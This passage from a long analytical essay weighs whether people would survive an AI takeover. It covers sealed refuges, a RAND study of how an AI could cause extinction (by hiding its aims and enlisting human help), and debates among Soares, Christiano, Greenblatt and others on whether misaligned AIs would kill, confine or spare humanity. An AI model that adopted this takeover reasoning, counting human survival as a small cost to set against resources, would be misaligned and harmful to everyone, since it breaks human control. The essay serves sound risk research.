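The smallest proposed groups would have little margin for accidents. At Salotti's minimum of 110, people would need all their working hours, about half of them for raising children, health care and other social tasks. Salotti's later standard for a reliable shelter requires three times as many available working hours as its people need. A larger group could share industrial work more widely, but if social tasks still took as much time per person, they would use about half of the available hours. The standard allows only a third for all necessary work, so adding people would never be enough to meet it.

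None of these estimates shows that so few people could make lamps and reactors. Beckstead quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks 100 people could not support an industrial society today, and perhaps not even a farming one. Hanson therefore suggests populating refuges with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, who could live without industry after the disaster. Salotti allows that a reliable shelter might need an underground city of a million people.

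On a habitable Earth, a few hundred survivors could fall back on simpler tools, and their descendants could rebuild over thousands of years. People in a sealed refuge would suffocate or starve without industry. They would therefore need either a far larger population than is required to avoid inbreeding, or machines that could do the work of the additional people.

### The case for human hardiness

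Most people would not start out in a sealed refuge, and killing everyone outside would be difficult. In 2025 researchers at RAND, an American research organization, studied whether an AI could do it. They began with the hypothesis that people are too numerous, dispersed and adaptable for AI to wipe out, and tested it against nuclear war, disease and climate change. Michael Vermeer, who led the research, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

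The team concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched every warhead. People could also survive ordinary climate change by moving, as far as the poles if necessary. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team judged that engineered disease and a deliberate, extreme heating of the planet could cause extinction.

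Whether 800,000 survivors would be enough depends on where they were. If the disease spared one person in 10,000 at random, a city of ten million would have about 1,000 survivors and a town of 20,000 about two. Many would be unable to farm or find one another. If entire isolated communities escaped instead, they would keep their families, skills and food supplies. Beckstead thinks, as do Turchin and Green, that a refuge might help most by providing an organized group that scattered survivors could join.

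According to the RAND team, an AI could cause extinction only if it aimed to, controlled the physical systems that could cause it, got people to help while hiding what it was doing, and could keep operating without people afterward. Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

That conclusion applies to the three threats the team studied, which did not include continued industrial growth. An AI economy would control its own factories and operate without human labor. It would not need to aim at extinction, and it might have no reason to hide if people considered its growth legitimate. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) agrees that to cause extinction, a disaster would have to reach virtually everyone, in all the environments where people live, but also gives large-scale modification of the environment as an example of how an AI indifferent to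 people might kill them all.

Being spread across the planet protects people well against dangers that have to travel from place to place, but not against a change in the whole planet. If the machines' waste heat kept growing, moving to the poles would help only until the heat had doubled a few more times.

### Whether a capable adversary would reach the survivors

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI would not have to kill everyone at once, because after people had permanently lost control, it could take as long as it liked to deal with the survivors. Turchin and Green suggest that a hostile AI might leave small, remote groups alone because finding them would take more resources than it was worth. They add that this might change over time, as it would if a growing economy made searches easier.

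Even a small yearly risk becomes serious in a permanent refuge. Suppose that people maintain ten refuges, and that each has a 1% chance of failing in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one remains after $t$ years is

$$1 - \left(1 - 0.99^t\right)^{10}.$$

The chance that at least one refuge survives is about 99% after 100 years, 6% after 500, and 0.04% after 1,000. The odds would be worse if the refuges shared a fault, or if an adversary that found one could use the same method to find the rest. They would be much better if people in the surviving refuges could replace the failed ones.

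Anaerobes have lasted partly because they can spread from old refuges to new ones, as those in the L'Atalante basin did. Polynesian settlers similarly sailed from one island to another. People in sealed bunkers would find this much harder, because they would need enough spare people and industry to build another bunker, and a way to cross a surface where they could not live. Traveling and building would also make them easier for an adversary to find.

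Turchin and Green look for islands with wind, sunlight or geothermal energy, useful ores and a good harbor. These features would help people survive without outside supplies, but they would also attract an expanding industry. Machines would have less use for a barren island, but people there would depend more on equipment they could not replace.

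## People kept alive by the AIs that displaced them

People who ran their own refuges would have to grow food under lamps and make the lamps. AIs that already ran the world's industry could easily do both for them. It is uncertain whether they would if they took power in an AI takeover, in which misaligned systems gain effectively all power without human consent. Researchers who have debated this mostly agree that a takeover would be a disaster, but they disagree about how many people would survive it.

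### The case that indifferent AIs would kill everyone

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, gives several reasons why AIs that had no concern for people would not leave them alone.

One is that living things can serve as fuel. Soares recalls that burning everything alive on a square meter of the Earth would release about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight there, which is roughly right for land. All life on Earth holds about $2 \times 10^{22}$ joules, enough to power today's economy for about 30 years, so AIs still confined to the Earth might want it. But the Sun gives off that much energy in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

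AIs could kill people indirectly by collecting the Sun's energy. If they built a Dyson sphere, a set of solar collectors surrounding the Sun, the Earth would go dark and freeze. People who had sheltered from the machines' waste heat would then also need protection from the cold.

Soares also expects AIs to worry about rivals. People who had built one superintelligence could build another, and killing them might be easier than watching them forever. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that an AI society could assign several superintelligent guards to each person without adding much to the resources needed to feed that person.

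If AIs are completely indifferent to people, even a tiny gain from killing them is reason enough to do it. Soares's conclusion therefore follows from his premise, and the dispute is mainly about whether AIs would be completely indifferent. How much concern they would need in order to spare people depends on how much they would give up by doing so.

### What sparing people would cost

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, estimated in a comment on Soares's post how much the AIs would lose by sparing people. He guessed that killing people would increase the AIs' resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Most of the loss would come from delay, because industry growing at full speed would wreck the human habitat. Christiano thought keeping the Earth livable would slow the AIs by closer to a month than a year.

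A month costs so little because the resources at stake are other galaxies. The universe is expanding, and galaxies continually pass out of reach. A ship that left today at nearly the speed of light could reach galaxies that are now up to about 16.5 billion light-years away. Each year of delay shortens this distance, $r$, by about one light-year. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, the share of the reachable volume $V$ lost in a year is

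$$\frac{\Delta V}{V} \approx \frac{3\,\Delta r}{r} = \frac{3}{16.5 \times 10^9} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{-10}.$$

A year's delay would therefore lose about one part in 5.5 billion, and a month's delay about one part in 66 billion. Both losses are within Christiano's range.

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, ranks three things that AIs might preserve, from the most expensive to the cheapest:

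- **The Earth.** Avoiding catastrophic damage to the planet would probably cost less than a billionth of the AIs' eventual resources. In the discussion that followed, Greenblatt put the delay at under three years and probably under one.
- **People's bodies.** Keeping people physically alive would probably delay industry by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.
- **Uploads.** These are computer copies of people's minds, made by scanning their brains. Keeping only uploads might cost a trillionth of the AIs' resources, or less.

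AIs with only slight concern for people might choose one of the less demanding options. Greenblatt notes that they could boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people alive in a shelter. They could expand at full speed until they had enough industry to build shelters, pause if necessary while they moved people in, and then continue.

The figures for lamp-grown food give a rough check on this. At 12 kilowatts of electricity per person, feeding eight billion people would take about $10^{14}$ watts, or five times the power humanity uses now. That is only one part in four trillion of the Sun's output, but the shelters would have to be ready long before the AIs could use the whole Sun. By the time waste heat had warmed the surface by about 7 K, the machines would be using 600 times humanity's present power, and the lamps would use about 0.8% of that. The share would shrink as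 the economy grew. If the economy doubled every year, feeding everyone would delay its growth by only about four days in all.

Building the shelters and moving people into them would take longer. To shelter everyone within a month, the AIs would have to move about 270 million people a day. They could avoid the rush by starting years before the surface became unlivable, but they would have to plan for people's survival while it was still a very minor concern. Saving only some people would take fewer resources. AIs that cared about the human species but not about individuals might shelter a few thousand people and let the rest die.

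### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt uses these costs to estimate what would happen to people if a takeover occurred. He counts a takeover as causing extinction if it leads to every human dying within 300 years. Uploading counts as death unless the person consents or would accept it on reflection.

He begins with industrial expansion. He thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, either because they cared or because someone else would reward them for it. But there is about a 20% chance that a small motivation would not be enough. The AIs might be too impatient to accept a delay, or be in a race with one another. They might also never get around to it, since even capable organizations are bad at carrying out very small priorities unrelated to their other work. The chance that a small motivation exists and is enough is therefore

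$$0.85 \times 0.80 = 0.68,$$

which Greenblatt rounds to 70%. He then becomes slightly more optimistic, because AIs might care a good deal about people (he gives this a 30% chance) or might not want to expand quickly. This leaves a chance of about 25% that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

He adds two other causes of death:

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
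|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | A further 10% chance that a large share of people die |
| AIs that want to kill people or alter them drastically | 4% | A further 4% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if industry has not already caused extinction | About 25% of people on average, including the cases of extinction |

Greenblatt puts the total chance of extinction at about 25%. Treating the three causes as independent gives 22%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, which brings the expected death toll to about half of humanity (25% + 26%). Christiano put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at around 50%.

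Greenblatt describes the post as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. His result depends heavily on his estimate of an 85% chance that AIs would care at least a little. One commenter found the argument reasonable but put that chance at no more than 10 to 15%. At 15%, the chance that a small motivation exists and is enough to keep people alive falls from about 70% to 12%, and death from industrial expansion becomes the most likely outcome.

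In later comments, Greenblatt guessed that about 60% of the case for a small motivation came from trade with others and 40% from the AIs' own concern. He also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity to about 35%.

### A low price and a willingness to pay it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues that AIs with no wish to keep people alive would not do so just because it took very little of their resources. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about $4.5 \times 10^{-10}$ of the sky, so leaving a gap in a Dyson sphere for the Earth's sunlight would deprive the AIs of that share of the Sun's energy. The same share of $170 billion, about what the businessman Bernard Arnault was worth, is $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a particular stranger $77, but he almost certainly will not.

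Critics answered that Arnault has given large sums to charity. Yudkowsky argues that rich people choose which causes they give to, and a stranger has no particular reason to expect any of the money. The comparison with Arnault refutes the claim that AIs would spare the Earth merely because space is so large. It does not show that AIs would have no interest in people, which Yudkowsky argues separately.

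Even an AI that cares somewhat about people might not spare them if it had to give up enough resources to do so. Suppose, as one commenter on Greenblatt's post did, that an AI counts each human death as a loss of 1 point and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. Killing all eight billion people would lose it eight billion points, so it would give up the Sun, worth 1,000 points, to save them. But a galaxy of 100 billion stars would be worth 100 trillion points, or 12,500 times as much as everyone alive. This AI would let everyone die rather than lose one galaxy, even if it had a billion of them.

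A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* made a similar objection using fruit as an example. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than filling 1% of the pantry with apples. By the same reasoning, AIs would spend a small share of their resources on people only if they had a reason to divide their spending, such as a liking for variety.

The disagreement can be stated as two ways of valuing resources. Let $x$ be what an AI spends on its main goals and $y$ what it spends on people, and let $w$ be a very small weight on people. If the AI maximizes

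$$(1-w)\,x + w\,y,$$

it will spend everything on its main goals, however rich it is. If it maximizes

$$(1-w)\ln x + w \ln y,$$

it will spend exactly the share $w$ on people. In the second case, each further unit spent on the main goals adds less than the one before, so even a minor goal is eventually worth some spending. With $w$ at a billionth, the AI would pay a price of a billionth.

Greenblatt defines slight caring as a willingness to spend a small share of one's resources, even after learning that one is extremely rich. Many people seem to care about others in this way. Even those who want to maximize happiness would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. His critic thinks this kind of caring is a quirk of human minds that AIs trained to pursue goals are unlikely to share. Neither side has direct evidence, because no one has observed an AI allocating resources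 on that scale.

### Whether AIs would care slightly

Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100. People spend much more than that on protecting the environment, on animals and on honoring gods they do not believe in. In comments on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he argues that people also care a little about what weaker creatures want, even when those creatures cannot reward them. People are the only example we have of a highly intelligent species, so he sees no good reason to be confident that AIs would care a million times less.

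Yudkowsky has argued that human kindness depends on accidents of human evolution, such as the need to trade favors and the use of empathy to predict what others will do. AIs would not share that history. Christiano replies that if so many separate causes produced kindness in people, it may not be so unlikely. Developers also train AIs on human writing and reward them for behaving kindly, though an AI can learn to appear kind without being kind.

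People have spent large sums guarding mountain gorillas, but they also wiped out the moas, which a small part of New Zealand could have supported. Slight concern for animals in general did not save the moas, because their hunters either did not share it or did not act on it.

What happened to people would also depend on how the AIs cared about them. One commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* would spend a large fraction of their resources to end factory farming, but would not mind a future without chickens. An AI with similar feelings about people might prevent their suffering and still let them die out. Soares thinks that AIs with some interest in people would probably reshape them into something they liked better. During the exchange, he moved somewhat toward the view that AIs might keep people and alter them instead of killing them. Christiano thinks that anyone trying to help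 others will usually notice if the recipients hate the help, and will try something else.

Another commenter asked why an AI with a trillionth of its motivation devoted to kindness might not have another trillionth devoted to enjoying others' suffering. Christiano agreed that AIs might have preferences about people that conflict with people's own, but he was arguing only against the idea that they would kill people out of complete indifference. If very small motives can determine what happens to people, as he believes, small cruel motives matter as much as small kind ones.

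*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* also links people's survival to the AIs having slight concern for them. It suggests that the machinery to protect people and stop them from becoming a threat would take only a fraction of the resources given to them. But it would take so little only once the AIs had a large advantage over people. Their advantage may be much smaller during the takeover itself, when many of the deaths in Greenblatt's estimate occur.

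### Few deaths or extinction

A later critic of Greenblatt's estimates expects a takeover to end in either relatively few deaths or extinction, with little chance of an outcome in between. The critic thinks people would fight desperately once they saw the planet becoming unlivable. If they didn't stop the AIs early, they would lose, and the AIs would have a reason to kill them all. Half of humanity would die as a side effect only if the AIs cared just enough to keep some people alive but not enough to save the rest.

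The critic also argues that societies tend to hold together until they suddenly fail. For example, hospitals keep deaths low during an epidemic, but if they are overwhelmed or drug factories close, deaths can rise more than tenfold. Airliner accidents are a looser comparison. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

The critic gives the following overall probabilities, which include futures without a takeover:

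| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny fraction of people kept alive in zoo-like conditions | 29% |
| AI kills more than 1% but less than 99% of people | 8% |
| AI kills less than 1% of people | 63% |

If a takeover occurred, the critic would expect about 89% of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50%.

The argument about resistance is strongest for weak AIs. AIs with a large enough advantage could disarm people without killing them, or move them into shelters before most of them understood why. Comparisons with epidemics and accidents also leave out that AIs building shelters could choose how many people to save, whether a thousand or everyone.

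The critic's first category also combines two outcomes with very different consequences for the survival of the species. A tiny fraction of humanity could still be 800,000 people, far more than are needed to avoid inbreeding. A remnant population, meaning the people left alive after most have died or been displaced, could therefore exist in the worst category as well as the middle one.

### When AIs compete

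So far, this section has measured what AIs would give up by sparing people as a share of everything they might eventually obtain. A single AI, or a group that made decisions together, could think of it that way. Competing AIs would care more about how much each of them obtained.

Suppose that two AIs each control half of an economy that doubles every year, and only one of them gives up some growth to spare people. If it falls $d$ doublings behind, its share of the economy becomes

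$$\frac{1}{1+2^d}.$$

| What the AI gives up | Its share after 10 years | Its share after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| One month of growth, once | 48.6% | 48.6% |
| One year of growth, once | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Each doubling takes 10% longer | 34.7% | 13.1% |

If only one AI waits a month to spare people, it ends up with about 3% less than it would otherwise have had. If both AIs waited a month, each would keep its half and lose only about one part in 66 billion of what it could eventually reach. An AI that spares people alone therefore loses nearly two billion times as much as it would if both did. It would lose even more if the AI that got ahead used its advantage to win a war.

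Christiano considers this kind of conflict among AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Moving a few days faster would barely increase the AIs' combined resources, but it could give one AI a much larger share. Greenblatt likewise makes an exception for AIs that cannot coordinate during a massive industrial race, but only if sparing people would take a substantial share of an individual AI's resources.

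The AIs could solve this problem by agreeing to wait, and only one of them would need to start the bargaining. If they all waited a month, the total loss would be so small that an AI with 1% of all resources could fully compensate the others with about one and a half billionths of its own. They would need some way to detect cheating, because an AI that secretly kept growing for a month would gain a lasting lead. An agreement would also help people only if at least one of the AIs asked for that. A commenter on Soares's post pointed out that AIs could agree to divide up the universe and leave people out of the negotiations. Another noted that colonial powers constantly fought one another, which made little difference to the people they conquered.

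Carlsmith (2025) explains in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* why some races would be harder to stop than others. In an arms race, both sides would usually prefer to spend less on weapons, so an agreement helps them both. Carlsmith contrasts this with "locusts", hypothetical AIs that want only to consume resources and spread as fast as possible. Locusts might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and they would have no reason to accept a limit on growth.

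Carlsmith adds that AIs with good values might have to protect "frail biological humans", a weakness their rivals would not share. An AI could protect software by copying it to many places, but it would have to maintain a habitat wherever it kept people. A rival could also attack or threaten the people to put pressure on the AI that cared about them. How much this would matter depends partly on whether attack or defense is easier in space, which Carlsmith considers an open question. If defense is easier, AIs that cared about people could fall behind their rivals and still keep those people safe.

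Competition among the AIs would harm people most in the early years, when feeding people would take a larger share of the economy's power than it would later. AIs that stopped competing after they had spread through the solar system would need only a small share of their power to protect people, if any were left.

### People as workers and trading partners

People might also survive by being useful to AIs, as gut anaerobes are to their hosts. They would have to provide something the AIs could not get another way with fewer resources.

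Some economists' reasoning suggests that people could always do useful work for AIs. According to the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo described in 1817, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, as long as each specializes in what it gives up the least to produce. In the same way, AIs that were better than people at every task might still gain by leaving some tasks to them.

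The principle does not guarantee that people could live on what they earned. Suppose a person's work is worth as much to an AI as what the AI could produce with one kilowatt of electricity. The AI would gain by buying the work for anything less. But if the person needs 12 kilowatts to grow food under lamps, the pay would cover less than a twelfth of the food. The AI would do better to let the worker starve than to supply all 12 kilowatts.

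Yudkowsky and Soares compare people to horses. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960, after cars, trucks and tractors had replaced them. Horses could still pull carts as well as before, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. Many of the remaining horses are alive because people like them. Soares expects AIs to replace people as trading partners as soon as the AIs can build better partners from the same materials.

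Carlsmith also expects human labor to become uncompetitive at almost every task, but he distinguishes people's labor from their influence. Parents who can't fight can still hire a guard to protect their children, and people might similarly prosper if capable AIs worked on their behalf. After a takeover, however, people would have lost the power to direct the AIs or the money to pay them.

Matthew Barnett, of the AI company Mechanize, argues that AIs might negotiate with people because they would lose a lot by fighting them. Rational opponents can usually find a settlement that leaves both better off than a war. A critic replied that AIs would never concede more than they would lose by killing everyone, which might be very little. Barnett has suggested that people might still live well on as little as 0.01% of the world's resources. But 0.01% of the Earth's land is about 15,000 square kilometers,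 which would put eight billion people at a density of more than 500,000 per square kilometer. At the density of Bangladesh, they would need about 4% of all land.

A share of 0.01% would be more than enough once AIs had harnessed the Sun, but people would have to survive until then, and the AIs would have to keep the agreement. As the AIs grew stronger, they would lose less and less by killing people, so the agreement might no longer be worth keeping. People could improve their position if they had a reliable way to punish a breach, such as a device that would destroy valuable equipment.

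AIs might have more use for people during a takeover. Greenblatt suggests that they might avoid killing people to keep human allies for a while. He argued in the comments that leaders of human coups often try to avoid bloodshed, and that AIs might have similar reasons to do so. Another commenter objected that coup leaders usually want living subjects to rule. AIs would not need subjects, so they would have less reason for restraint once they could run industry alone.

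Greenblatt counts most on trade with other powerful beings. AIs might eventually meet aliens who cared about people and would offer something in exchange for their survival. AIs might also engage in acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. For example, a civilization that had kept control of its AIs might run simulations of AIs that had just taken over, and reward those that spared their people. An AI that could not tell whether it was in such a simulation would then have a reason to spare people.

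These ideas work only if someone cares about people in particular, has enough resources to trade for their survival, and reasons in a way the AIs expect and respond to. Greenblatt thinks a tiny fraction of such beings would be enough, because keeping people alive would take so few resources. The commenter who doubted that AIs would care gave trade with aliens only a 5 to 10% chance of saving people. Others might also offer the AIs more for the resources people need, in order to use them for something else.

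Buyers might also be content with records of people. AIs could scan everyone's brains, store the scans without running them, and revive people later if a buyer wanted them. This would cost much less than a shelter. Soares considers it plausible that AIs would sell stored minds to aliens, but points out that most people would regard the process as death.

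## Whether survival at the margins counts as avoiding catastrophe

Stored scans of people's brains would preserve something of humanity, but few people would call that survival. Living survivors are a harder case. Consider three outcomes, each of which starts with eight billion people and ends with AIs in control of the Earth:

- In the shelters, 5,000 people live in sealed quarters, and everyone else has died.
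- On the reserve, 50 million people live in the open on land that the AIs protect, but they cannot leave it. Everyone else has died.
- In the comfortable world, all eight billion people are alive and healthy and run their private lives as they like, but they have no power over the AIs or over humanity's future.

Humanity avoids extinction in all three. Whether it avoids catastrophe depends on the definition, and above all on whether people's situation could ever change.

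### Definitions of existential catastrophe

Nick Bostrom proposed the original definition of existential risk in a 2002 essay. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, quotes it as a risk that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe solely as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which can leave a world without people, a world without civilization, or an inescapable dystopia. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gives the example of survivors who must remain foragers forever because a disaster has ruined their environment.

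*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three endpoints. Extinction means that no members of *Homo sapiens* remain alive. In irreversible civilizational collapse, people may survive but permanently lose the capacity to maintain or rebuild a viable civilization. In permanent disempowerment, people lose meaningful influence over civilization's direction and any realistic way to regain it, though they might still be numerous and prosperous.

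If the three outcomes were permanent, these definitions would probably classify them as follows:

| Outcome | Bostrom | Ord | Sienicki and Sienicki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelters | Potential drastically curtailed | Unrecoverable collapse | Collapse and disempowerment |
| Reserve | Potential drastically curtailed | Collapse or dystopia, depending on conditions there | Disempowerment, and perhaps collapse |
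| Comfortable world | Potential curtailed, unless the AIs' own future counts | Lost potential, though hardly a dystopia | Disempowerment |

The reserve is hard to classify because 50 million people, about as many as live in South Korea, could run universities, hospitals and a good deal of industry. If the AIs let them, they would have a civilization but no say in anything outside the reserve.

The comfortable world fits Ord's categories badly. Ord describes an unrecoverable dystopia as having "little or no value", and eight billion pleasant lives surely have some value. But he does not regard comfort as enough. *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (Nautilus, 2020), an extract from the book, cites the story *With Folded Hands* as an example of how an attempt at utopia could go terribly wrong. In the story, robots protect people from danger so thoroughly that people have almost nothing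 left to do.

Bostrom's wording raises another difficulty, because AIs built on Earth are arguably Earth-originating intelligent life themselves. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) argues that the replacement of people by AIs need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if the AIs were intelligent and sentient. Even AIs without feelings might create other beings that lived well. By similar reasoning, the Great Oxidation Event was a gain for life as a whole because it made animals possible, whatever it did to the anaerobes. But nobody knows whether AIs would have experiences of any value, and even if they did, those experiences would not compensate the people the AIs had displaced. Sienicki and Sienicki count only human influence, and note that counting successors as well would require revising their classification.

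### When the loss is permanent

None of the three outcomes would be an existential catastrophe if people eventually recovered. The same 5,000 survivors could found a new civilization or die out.

Sienicki and Sienicki insist that a claim of permanence needs evidence beyond that of terrible damage. A society that has not recovered by a certain date may still recover later, and a low estimated chance of recovery does not show that recovery is impossible.

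Greaves suggests a definition that allows for this uncertainty. An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, where the whole value is what people would lose if they all died immediately and painlessly. Suppose that survivors have a chance $q$ of recovering completely, and that if they don't recover they keep a share $s$ of the value the future would have had. The event is then an existential catastrophe if

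$$(1-q)(1-s) > \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction that counts as large. Greaves suggests 90% but considers 50% reasonable too.

As a crude measure, let value be proportional to the number of people alive. The reserve then keeps 0.6% of the value of a future with eight billion people, and the shelters keep 0.00006%. Both outcomes are existential catastrophes if the chance of recovery is below roughly 10% when $\alpha$ is 90%, or below roughly 50% when $\alpha$ is 50%. The threshold is nearly the same for both, even though the reserve holds 10,000 times as many people as the shelters.

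The number of survivors matters more for its effect on the chance of recovery. People in shelters could come out if the surface cooled again, but if each shelter had a 1% yearly risk of failure, it is unlikely that any of ten shelters would last 1,000 years. Fifty million people on habitable land could wait much longer, but their recovery would depend on a decision by the AIs or on the AIs' disappearance.

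The AIs might never let people leave the reserve. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* supposes that competent AIs could prevent their values from drifting, so even a slight concern for people would last indefinitely and keep them safe. The AIs' unwillingness to share power would presumably last as well, which would keep people confined to the reserve.

The survivors might not know whether recovery was possible. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that AI has made impossible to overthrow, although only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else rationally hopes for a recovery that cannot happen. Greaves thinks it most natural to say that the catastrophe occurred when the dictatorship took over, and that people would merely learn of it later. The inhabitants of the reserve could live in the same uncertainty for thousands of years, especially if the AIs had promised to release them.

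Humanity could also avoid one of the endpoints and still reach another. Greenblatt estimates a 75% chance that humanity would survive an AI takeover, but the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe after a takeover could still be almost zero, because if people could never reverse it, every survivor would remain disempowered.

### Whether comfort would be enough

The comfortable world is the most disputed case, because nobody in it has died or suffered. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that something like it is the likely result if companies soon build AIs that can develop technology without people.

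According to the post, people would probably live well because advanced AIs would have no use for them. Farmers keep animals in miserable conditions because they profit from doing so, and conquerors have often mistreated the peoples they ruled to exploit them. AIs that needed nothing from people would have no such reason to mistreat them. If they chose to keep people at all, they could look after them as well as the resources set aside for them allowed.

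According to the post, that allotment would be too small. About four billion galaxies are within reach, and humanity might get a tiny sliver of them. People who wanted to become as capable as the strongest AIs would never have enough matter and energy to do it. A small allotment would also limit how long people and their civilization could last in the very distant future, when resources everywhere run low. By the post's reasoning, delaying such AIs by 1,000 years would therefore be worthwhile if humanity could then keep much more.

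These figures greatly change how the comfortable world rates under Greaves's formula. Suppose the AIs left humanity one star, and each of the four billion galaxies has 100 billion stars. Humanity's share would be one part in $4 \times 10^{20}$. If value is proportional to resources, the comfortable world loses almost everything and is hardly better than the shelters. But compared with a future in which eight billion people stayed on Earth, it loses no people, so only the loss of power counts against it.

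It may seem absurd to class the loss of galaxies that nobody has visited with the death of everyone alive. Most people judge a future against the present, and by that standard the comfortable world could be an improvement. But if AIs from Earth spread through those galaxies, they would show that an Earth civilization could reach them. People could still disagree about whether they had lost anything they had reason to want. Someone who thinks more good lives are always better will say they had lost nearly everything, while someone who thinks humanity needs only a reasonable number of people, living well for a long time, will see a much smaller loss.

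One commenter on the post doubts that the comfortable world would last, calling it a fragile equilibrium. If the AIs valued people slightly less, they would use the resources for something else and people would die out, and if they valued people slightly more, people's preferences would carry some weight and they would not be powerless. The range between these may be wider than the commenter suggests, because AIs could care enough to keep people alive but not nearly enough to give them a real share of power. By the estimates of Christiano and Greenblatt, keeping people alive might require less than a billionth of the AIs' resources, while a real share of power would require far more.

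The writer Zvi Mowshowitz is more pessimistic in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He expects people to voluntarily hand over more and more power, even if each AI obeys its user, until AIs control the future and a growing share of resources. He thinks people would be unlikely to survive this for long, in which case the comfortable world would end in extinction.

Another objection is that people may have little control to lose. David Manheim, commenting on *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (2025), points out that disempowerment implies losing control that people now have, and that writers on the subject define this control poorly. A typical person today has almost no influence over humanity's future and might notice little difference in the comfortable world.

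Sienicki and Sienicki offer a partial answer based on meaningful agency, by which they mean people's practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape important goals, challenge decisions and revise the rules that govern AI. This ability is unevenly distributed and often used badly, but people have used similar abilities to outlaw slavery and ban dangerous chemicals. In the comfortable world, people could not correct a mistake even by acting together. Their comfort would depend on the AIs' continued goodwill, much as gorillas' survival depends on human goodwill.

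### Parfit's comparison

These outcomes might still be much better than extinction, whatever one calls them. Most discussions of how much better begin with the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared three possibilities in *Reasons and Persons* (1984): peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

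His reason was the length of the future. Civilization is only a few thousand years old, while the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion. If 1% of people survive, their descendants could still have nearly all of that time. One percent of today's population is about 80 million people, and if they grew by 1% a year, they would be back to eight billion in about 460 years.

The reserve has nearly as many people as Parfit's survivors, but they do not inherit an empty Earth. If their land can support only 50 million people and they can never leave, they get only 0.6% of the rest of human history that Parfit had in mind, measured in people. The reserve is then much closer to extinction than to peace. On this measure, Parfit's ranking holds only if survivors keep more than half of the future's expected value. For a group as small as those in the shelters or on the reserve, recovery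 must therefore be more likely than not. This condition is Greaves's test with $\alpha$ set at 50%.

Even a small share of an enormous future can include many people. If people lived to 80, a reserve of 50 million that lasted a billion years would be home to about 625 trillion people, more than 5,000 times as many as have ever lived. Shelters with 5,000 places would house about 62 billion people over the same period, but only about 62,000 if they failed after 1,000 years. Parfit's reason for preferring survival to extinction is therefore weaker when only a small population survives, but it still applies, and it is much stronger if that population can last.

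### How people judge extinction and near-extinction

Parfit's guess about popular opinion was right. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Most participants ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst. The researchers then asked these participants whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. They counted those who chose the second and third as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

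Other participants read altered versions. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras. In another, it made people sterile instead of killing them. A third version reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived, and a fourth told them that this future would be far better than the present, without war, crime or sadness. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad.

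| Version | 1,251 British people | 855 Americans | 196 Oxford students | 71 people devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people normally focus on the deaths, most of which would already occur in a catastrophe that kills 80% of people. When something draws their attention away from the victims or toward the future, more of them agree with Parfit. The evidence for this is fairly consistent, though the effect of the sterility version among Americans could have been due to chance. The researchers also recruited only a small group of people devoted to reducing existential risk, through a newsletter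 and social media, so that group's answers mainly confirm that the question measures something relevant.

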